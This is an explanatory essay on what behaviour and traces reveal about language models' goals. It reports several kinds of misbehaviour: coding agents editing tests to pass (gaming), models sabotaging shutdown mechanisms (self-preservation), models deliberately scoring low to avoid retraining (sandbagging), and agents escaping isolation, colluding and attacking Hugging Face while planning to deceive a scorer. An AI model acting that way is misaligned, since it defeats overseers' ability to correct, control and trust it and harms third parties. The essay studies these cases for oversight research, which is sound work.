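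Luck may account for part of this figure. In an open maze, if the goal lies diagonally from the model, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so many moves would be optimal even on a badly wrong map. Across all moves, 87% were optimal on the real maze and 83% on the decoded one, so the real maze explained the model's behaviour better. The decoded maps explained more moves than the real maze when the researchers considered up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal, but a larger set of possible beliefs can make almost any move look sensible. It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found, since changing the model's activity in a single layer had no effect on its moves.

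The researchers had written the intended goal in the prompt, so they could hold the reward function fixed and look for errors in the planner. If they had known neither the reward function nor the planner, they could have explained the same moves by a better map and a different goal.

### Inferring values from moves

In October 2026, a group that included some of the same researchers tried to infer values as well as beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, recorded 3,194 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in one maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They assumed that it compares its moves by the value $g$ of the square each one leads to, with Boltzmann noise:

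$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, g(s'_a)\big),$$

where $s'_a$ is the situation after move $a$. They set $\beta$ to 1, treated $g$ as a weighted sum of features of the model's internal activity, and chose the weights that made its moves most likely.

The fitted values predicted 29% of held-out moves using features from before the model's reasoning and 45% using features from after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The same method recovered the pattern much better from the moves of an optimal planner, so the low figures aren't due only to the method. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show whether the model values the key for its own sake or only as a way through the door.

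Okcu and colleagues then combined these values with beliefs decoded by probes. They divided the expected loss from each move into a *belief-action gap*, which is the loss compared with the best move given the model's beliefs, and the value of knowing the true situation. Suppose the model's beliefs give left a 60% chance of being the correct move and right a 40% chance, and the correct move is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Going right has an expected value of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for going left, so the belief-action gap is 0.2. Knowing the true situation would raise the 0.6 to 1, so the value of that knowledge is 0.4. The total expected loss from going right is the sum of the two, 0.6.

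The model's moves agreed better with its decoded beliefs after reasoning, even though the probes decoded its location less accurately. Averaged over all decisions, the belief-action gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, while the value of knowing the true situation rose from 0.21 to 0.31. Having the right information didn't always prevent mistakes, since in three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway.

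These results depend on values that predict fewer than half of the model's moves. The researchers also fitted separate values to the moves chosen before and after reasoning. Values that fit the chosen moves more closely make those moves look better, so part of the fall in the gap may come from the closer fit. Okcu and colleagues caution that they recovered an inferred preference structure rather than the model's true values.

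### Weighing honesty against kindness

Researchers can build more psychology into the planner when they study a familiar kind of choice. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of human politeness. In their task, someone has baked a cake and asks for an opinion, and the language model chooses among eight replies such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The prompt also reveals the speaker's true opinion on a scale from one to five stars. The probability of a reply $u$ is

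$$P(u) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}]\big).$$

The three utilities $U$ represent giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The weights $\omega$ show how much each utility matters, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$.

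Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks one star is 80% likely and expects 1.2 stars, while one who hears "not amazing" thinks one star is 30% likely and expects 2.3. A reply's accuracy is the logarithm of the probability the listener gives to the true rating, and its kindness is the average rating the listener expects. If we leave out appearances and set $\alpha$ to 1, a speaker who gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and kindness 0.2 says "terrible" 1.8 times as often as "not amazing". With equal weights, "not amazing" becomes slightly more common. Murthy and colleagues do the reverse and infer the weights from how often a model chooses each reply.

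Researchers tested Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models with different amounts of reasoning. Telling a model to be informative, to be kind or to balance the two shifted the inferred weights on information and kindness in the expected direction. This is a useful check because the researchers knew which goal they had given the model. The shifts were larger than those of human participants given the same instructions. In general, models that reasoned gave more weight to information and less to kindness.

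The average squared error on held-out choices was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. The fitted weights clearly contain information, but random weights are easy to beat. The method also assumes that language models weigh the same considerations as people, so if a model avoids "terrible" because the word is rare in polite conversation, the method will count this as kindness.

### Asking models what they prefer

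In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly ask a model directly which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit a number, called a utility, to each outcome. They treat inconsistent answers as noise. This method can compare outcomes that no experimenter could arrange, but the answers may depend on how the question presents the outcomes.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when A comes second. If the observer always lists A first, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ implies that A is better by 2.2. If A always comes second, B seems better by 0.41. If both orders appear equally often, the model chooses A 65% of the time, which implies that A is better by 0.62, but the observer still has to assume that the effect of order is a bias and not part of the preference. Murthy and colleagues shuffled the replies in every question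 to avoid this problem.

Wording is harder to balance because there are so many ways to ask the same question. Okcu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how much wording can matter. They interrupted a model's reasoning about a move in a maze, added a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct, and forced it to choose. Whenever the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 70%, it switched to the suggested one. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed its choice only 9.6% of the time. But these figures don't measure how easily a model would change its answer about, say, saving lives or money.

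Some answers vary even when the wording of the question stays the same. Hägele and colleagues report that Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every run. An observer could fit a utility function to such answers, but it might describe an average of many attitudes that the model expresses in different runs. A model may also act differently from how it answers, like the one that reported a wall and walked into it.

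### Predicting choices and recovering a training objective

Most of these studies test an inferred goal by using it to predict choices the researchers didn't use to infer it. This guards against fitting chance patterns. But it can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same choices, as with the mouse whose cheese was in the darkest corner.

A stricter test is to hide a known reward function, infer it from behaviour and see how well the inferred one works. Researchers do this routinely outside the study of language models' own goals. In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues' *GRACE* (2026), for example, a language model uses examples of expert behaviour to write a reward function as computer code. The researchers then train a new agent with that function and score it by the true reward. On a simulated four-legged robot, the agent scored 5,707, compared with 6,239 for one trained on the true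 reward.

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), Joselowitz and colleagues apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models trained to produce less toxic text. The observer knows what the training was meant to achieve, so they can compare the inferred reward function with that aim. A Bayesian version of the method would also show how much uncertainty remained about the reward function, though the result would still depend on the assumed planner.

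The usual form of such training makes the planner partly known. It maximises a reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. If training reaches its optimum, the new model $\pi_1$ gives a reply $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\lambda)$, so

$$r(y) - r(z) = \lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi_1(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi_1(z)}{\pi_0(z)}\right].$$

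The same comparison revealed the preferences of a mouse that was still learning. Suppose a model gives tactful replies 20% of the time and blunt ones 80% before training, then 45% and 55% afterwards. With $\lambda = 1$, training rewarded tact by 1.19 more than bluntness. An observer who saw only the trained model would infer that training rewarded bluntness by 0.20 more, because the model's earlier habit still makes blunt replies more common.

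Murthy and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's earlier training can strongly affect the goals inferred from its behaviour. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with two sets of feedback and two training methods, and inferred the weights at regular intervals. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of original model seemed to affect the final weights more than the choice of feedback or method did. The final weights may therefore mostly reflect what the model had learned earlier, and could mislead an observer who takes them as a sign of what the feedback rewarded.

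Researchers could recover the training reward exactly and still not know what goal the model pursues. If every tactful reply in the feedback was also long, a model that favours tact and one that favours length would receive the same reward throughout training. Researchers would need prompts where the tactful reply is the short one to tell the two models apart.

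## What can a deployed model's traces establish about its goals?

In a laboratory, researchers can write prompts in which the tactful reply is also the short one. After a company releases a model, users write the prompts, and the company has only *traces* to study. A trace records one run of the model: its inputs, actions, tool results and any reasoning it wrote down. There may be millions of traces, but nobody designed them to distinguish one goal from another.

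### Why traces are difficult evidence

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix software so that it passes a set of tests, and in 12% of runs it edits the tests instead. This figure may not describe any particular model. If the company updated the agent halfway through the runs, the old version may have edited tests in 22% of its runs and the new one in 2%. Prompts, users, tools and sampling settings also vary from run to run.

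Nobody assigns these conditions at random, so comparisons between traces can mislead. Suppose a fifth of all tasks are hard, and the agent edits the tests in 40% of hard tasks and 5% of easy ones. The overall rate is again 12%. If users switch on longer reasoning only for hard tasks, edits will appear in 40% of runs with longer reasoning and 5% of runs without it. An engineer might conclude that longer reasoning makes the agent cheat, even if the setting has no effect.

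Traces also leave out most of the options the agent had. For example, it could perhaps have asked the user whether the tests were right. Its failure to ask is evidence about its goal only if it considered asking and decided against it. An observer who can't tell whether it did may mistake the omission for a preference, as with the diner whose restaurant had run out of steak.

Investigators often see a trace only because somebody found it alarming. If a model does something strange once in 100,000 runs, a million runs will contain about ten examples, enough for a worrying report even though the model almost never behaves this way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. A single trace can still prove that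 a model is capable of something harmful, but it is weak evidence of what the model generally tries to do.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Even unlimited traces from one environment may not show what a model will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that is unusually easy to interpret. It always makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its beliefs, and the observer can see the utility of every outcome. The observer therefore knows the goal and has to infer only the agent's beliefs about cause and effect.

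They represent these beliefs by a *structural causal model*, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. Such a model also predicts what would happen if somebody set one variable by hand. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if it is right about the effects of every decision there:

$$\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every decision } d.$$

Here $V$ stands for all the variables, $P_d$ for their actual probabilities after decision $d$, and $\hat P_d$ for the probabilities the agent expects. The agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

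In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%. Among the 40% of patients who have good blood pressure, treatment 1 cures everybody and treatment 0 cures half. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The records contain no cases of the other 60% of patients having good blood pressure, so a grounded AI may believe anything about how they would respond if they did, even though treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice.

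| What the AI believes about the other 60% | Cured by treatment 1 | Cured by treatment 0 | Advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only treatment 0 would cure them | 40% | 80% | −0.4 |
| Only treatment 1 would cure them | 100% | 20% | 0.8 |

The smallest possible advantage is −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

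Theorem 1 turns this reasoning into a general test. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{P_{d^*}}[Y \mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z),$$

where $z$ is the new condition and $Y$ is the utility, between 0 and 1. The left side is the worst that the AI could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best that it could expect from $d^*$. In the example, 0.4 is not greater than 0.2 + 0.6. If more than two thirds of the patients had had good blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

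For the coding agent, the new condition might be that nobody monitors it. If only 5% of its traces come from unmonitored runs, it may believe almost anything about what would happen without monitoring in the other 95%. The agent's beliefs would be easier to infer if it had also learned the effects of its decisions in an experiment that switched monitoring off at random. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that something about its environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain (Theorem 3).

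Real agents make mistakes, and observers rarely know their exact goals, so Bellot and colleagues also consider weaker assumptions. If the agent notices only utility differences above some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than that threshold. The table shows how other weaker assumptions affect the medical example.

| Assumption about the AI | Smallest advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest advantage of treatment 0 |
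|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs and an observed goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Beliefs that may be wrong by up to 0.1 | about −0.55 | about −0.88 |
| Its own idea of health, which agrees with the medical measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Its own idea of health, with no known link to the medical measure | −1 | −1 |

If the observer knows of no link between the AI's goal and the measured goal, it can infer no more than it could without records. Knowing more about how the variables affect one another can narrow the ranges again.

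Investigators may also want to know whether an agent believed its decision was unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as fair in the agent's view if the agent thinks it would have served a person equally well had that person belonged to another group. They prove that behaviour can never show that the agent thinks its decision is unfair, or that it thinks the decision is even close to fair. Behaviour does limit what the agent can believe about harm, but the published formula for those limits is wrong. If both treatments cured everybody, the formula would imply that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 certainly harms the patient, although nobody would be worse off. A standard calculation from the original cure rates shows that the agent may believe this choice harms between 0% and 40% of patients.

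### Noise or a consistent response?

Engineers who can rerun the coding agent can at least check whether it edits tests at random or only on certain tasks. Suppose they pick a task at random and run it five times, and the agent edits the tests every time. If each run has an independent 12% chance of an edit, the probability of this result is $0.12^5$, or 0.000025. If 12% of tasks always trigger an edit and the rest never do, the probability is 0.12, about 4,800 times as high.

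Engineers usually choose a task because they have already seen an edit there, so they shouldn't count the run where they saw it. If four further runs all contain an edit, the evidence is just as strong, because that result has a probability of 0.0002 under independent noise and 1 if the task always triggers an edit.

Running many tasks five times each also reveals intermediate cases:

| Explanation | Tasks with no edits | One to four edits | Five edits |
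|---|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 12% chance of an edit | 52.8% | 47.2% | 0.0025% |
| 24% of tasks trigger an edit half the time | 76.75% | 22.5% | 0.75% |
| 12% of tasks always trigger an edit | 88% | 0% | 12% |

All three explanations give the same overall rate of 12%, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them, as with any mixture of policies. The runs must be independent, because if the agent can read notes it left during an earlier run, five edits may come from one decision.

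Repetition can show that the agent responds consistently to a task, but not why. It may want a passing score, or it may believe that the tests are faulty. It may have taken the instruction "make the tests pass" as permission to change them, or training may have left it with a habit of editing tests that serves no present goal. Each explanation could produce five edits out of five. To tell them apart, the engineers have to change the task:

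| Explanation | If told that the tests are correct | If hidden tests decide the score | If told not to edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a passing score | Still edits | Stops | Stops if it expects edits to cost it the score |
| It believes the tests are faulty | Stops | Still edits | Stops |
| It thinks it has permission | Still edits | Still edits | Stops |
| It has a habit of editing | Still edits | Still edits | Still edits |

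An explicit ban is the obvious change to try first. It should usually work under three of the four explanations, so if the edits stop, the engineers have a useful remedy but still don't know much about the agent's goal.

### Does resisting shutdown show a wish to survive?

*Shutdown resistance* is similarly hard to interpret. Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that, in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Such a model may want to survive, or it may just want to finish the maths and be unsure which instruction takes priority.

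Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
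| Told that allowing the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| Also told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs in each of the last three conditions. Gemini's 7% compliance rate uses a strict definition that also counts attempts to save its results or submit them early as failures to comply, so Gemini did not necessarily sabotage the other 93% of runs.

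The last condition is the best evidence against a strong wish to survive. A model that wanted to survive for its own sake would have the same reason to resist after submitting its answers, but a model that only wanted to finish would have none. Clearer instructions are weaker evidence, because a model may want to survive but want to obey even more. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Under a Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the reward for obeying must then exceed the reward for resisting by at least 5.8. This is consistent with a reward of 6 for obeying and 0 for surviving, but also with 9 for obeying and 3 for surviving.

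When the researchers made the priority clear, they also told the model to keep asking for problems, because it had sometimes responded to the shutdown message by doing nothing. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been attempts to comply.

Palisade's own results fit the ambiguity explanation less well. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes a prompt that told models to put shutdown ahead of any other instruction. This reduced resistance without ending it, though the instruction is hard to call ambiguous. Palisade's clearer prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's own wording in Google DeepMind's environment. *Incomplete Tasks* reports that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message. A strong wish to survive doesn't explain this sensitivity to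 wording and position either.

Both groups now connect the resistance with unfinished tasks, but researchers still disagree about how worrying that is. In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, one reader argues that it is dangerous because a model that works out that shutdown would keep it from finishing one task can work out the same for almost any task. The reader adds that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results show only that models follow instructions and reason about the task in front of them, not that training has given them a general tendency to preserve themselves. The experiment covers only one kind of task, so it can't settle the disagreement.

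### What did the changed prompt change?

Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, describe another case in which apparent self-preservation largely disappeared after a change of prompt. They told each model that it was taking a test for deployment. A document in the test environment added that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed and would be trained to remove the skill. DeepSeek R1, which could score nearly 100%, scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 did so in 31.6%.

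R1's written reasoning suggested that it was confused. It often quoted a line saying that the developers wanted to determine whether it could be deployed, combined this with the 50% rule, and concluded that the developers wanted a low score. After Gerson and Aditya revised the prompt and the document, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and zero for o3. They concluded that the low scores came entirely from confusion.

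The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Gerson and Aditya removed the confusing line, but they also made the document longer and moved the warning into a list of past changes, with a note that models wouldn't see it during the test. The document still said that the policy applied. A model that cared about being deployed but missed the warning would also have stopped failing on purpose. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could remove the confusing line and leave the warning where it was.

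Their companion post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, recognises this difficulty. It calls changing the prompt by far the most effective way to check an explanation, but notes that it can be hard to know what a change altered. It recommends using several methods that are unlikely to share the same errors. After a commenter disputed the result for o3, one of the authors replied that they regretted the strong wording and were less sure about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

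### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident?

The most detailed study of motive in real traces is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. The report concludes that the agents seem to have been more interested in finding out how the automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers to the test.

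METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had better evidence of the agents' goals than a few alarming quotations. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had a way to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible to solve as intended. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint work before the attack aimed to get around that check.

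The agents' belief was false. As METR understands it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. An observer who assumed the agents' beliefs were correct might conclude from their failure to submit those answers that they didn't care about the score. Their written reasoning makes the false belief a much better explanation.

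Stealing answers and studying the scorer are both ways to get a passing score, so METR's conclusion is about the agents' immediate aim. The traces show less about why they pursued a score this way. METR reports that agents recognised the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and were inclined to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. METR didn't investigate whether this training caused the behaviour.

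The 700 agents that joined the attack on the company provide weaker evidence about goals than 700 independent decisions to attack would. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and they joined a project already under way, read one another's messages and took assignments from one another.

METR reports several limits on its evidence. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 7% contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, although all those METR found were small, obvious tests. Most transcripts were also missing some activity. The investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR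 couldn't rule out that they had sometimes been deceptive.

Some findings also depended on definitions. METR estimates that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but the estimate rose to about 50% under looser criteria that also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from research use, so they couldn't test whether it would still take part in an attack if given the same task with a truthful description of the scorer. The explanation therefore relies on what the agents did and wrote at the time. That record is good evidence of what most of them were trying to achieve in those few days, but much weaker evidence of what the model would do under other conditions.

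### How much does written reasoning show?

In all three cases, investigators relied on reasoning that the models wrote before they acted. This text can reveal beliefs and plans that actions alone would not, such as the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. But the text is itself model output, so an observer needs some account of how the text relates to the model's decision.

Okcu and colleagues studied when a model's decision forms during its reasoning. For 1,276 decisions by GPT-OSS-20B in a maze, they interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model assigned an average probability of 35% to the move it eventually made. In the last quarter, the average was 92%. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the median decision settled 49% of the way through the reasoning.

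In 753 cases, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model committed to a move. In 99.87% of these, the model's preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. A reason that appears late in the text may therefore justify a choice the model has already made. It may also be part of a genuine check that happens to confirm the choice, and we can't tell which from the timing alone.

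The reasoning does affect the model's choices, however. When the researchers gave the model part of its reasoning from a different decision, its forced choice followed the transplanted text. Their edits to the model's internal activity affected its moves much less. All these results come from one small model in one maze, so the timing may be quite different in a long software task.

Some written statements are better evidence of motive than others. Suppose a coding agent that believes the tests are faulty says so in 90% of runs, and one that only wants a passing score gives the same reason as an excuse in 30%. Reading this statement once triples the odds of the innocent explanation relative to the other. Five independent statements would multiply those odds by 243. But if training has taught the model to make this excuse every time, the other four add very little. An admission is usually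 more informative, because an agent that believed the tests were faulty would hardly ever write that they were correct and that changing them would raise its score.

The Hugging Face transcripts contain many admissions of this kind. The agents planned in writing to deceive the scorer, and METR noticed that they seemed unconcerned that their reasoning might be read. One possible explanation, according to METR, is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. If so, the text was useful partly because the agents had not learned to hide anything in it, and a model trained to keep suspicious statements out of its reasoning might give investigators much less evidence.

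Outside readers also have to trust someone else's selection of traces. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning in METR's public report, so METR paraphrased others, and researchers studying o3 couldn't see its full reasoning. Where the text is available, the best check is to change the circumstance the model gives as its reason and see whether its behaviour changes too. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read in Gemini's reasoning that it was worried about its unfinished task, so they tested this by moving the shutdown to after the task.

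### What should a report on a model's goal contain?

A company that finds its coding agent editing tests should first report how it found the traces, including the number of runs searched, the model versions and settings, the definition of an edit, and any missing or unreliable parts of the record. It should then list the goals that could explain the edits and the errors that could produce them without any such goal. The list should include both the goal of a high score and a false belief that the tests are faulty, because either may fit every trace.

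The company should also report the predictions it drew from each explanation before changing the task. Gerson and Aditya suggest checking whether the instructions have only one clear meaning, whether the situation is realistic, and whether anything in it nudges the model towards the behaviour. In one of their environments, a note from an earlier copy of the model told it to leave a file out of its report and warned that mentioning the file would lead to retraining. If the model omits the file, it may want to avoid retraining or may just be following the note.

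Suppose the company's engineers replay fifty tasks that reliably trigger edits, twenty times each. The agent edits the tests in 96% of runs with the original prompt, in 95% when told that the tests are correct, and in 3% when told that hidden tests will decide its score. These results count strongly against the explanations based on faulty tests, permission and habit. They fit well with a wish for a passing score, but the mention of hidden tests may also have made the agent think that somebody was watching. The engineers could test this by telling the agent that a person will review its work, while still scoring it on the visible tests.

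The traces so far show that this version of the agent edits tests on these tasks when doing so raises its score. It may be responding to the score, to the chance of being caught, or to both. The traces don't establish what the agent would do in a different job. They also don't establish whether its goal is the score itself or satisfying the user, with the score as a sign that it has done so, because either goal would produce the same edits in every run so far.

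Outside investigators need access to the model to do this kind of work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading developers' agents acted against users' wishes, escaped from a test or fabricated results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data. By running a model, researchers can test rival explanations of its behaviour, and the training data may show which of its habits training rewarded.
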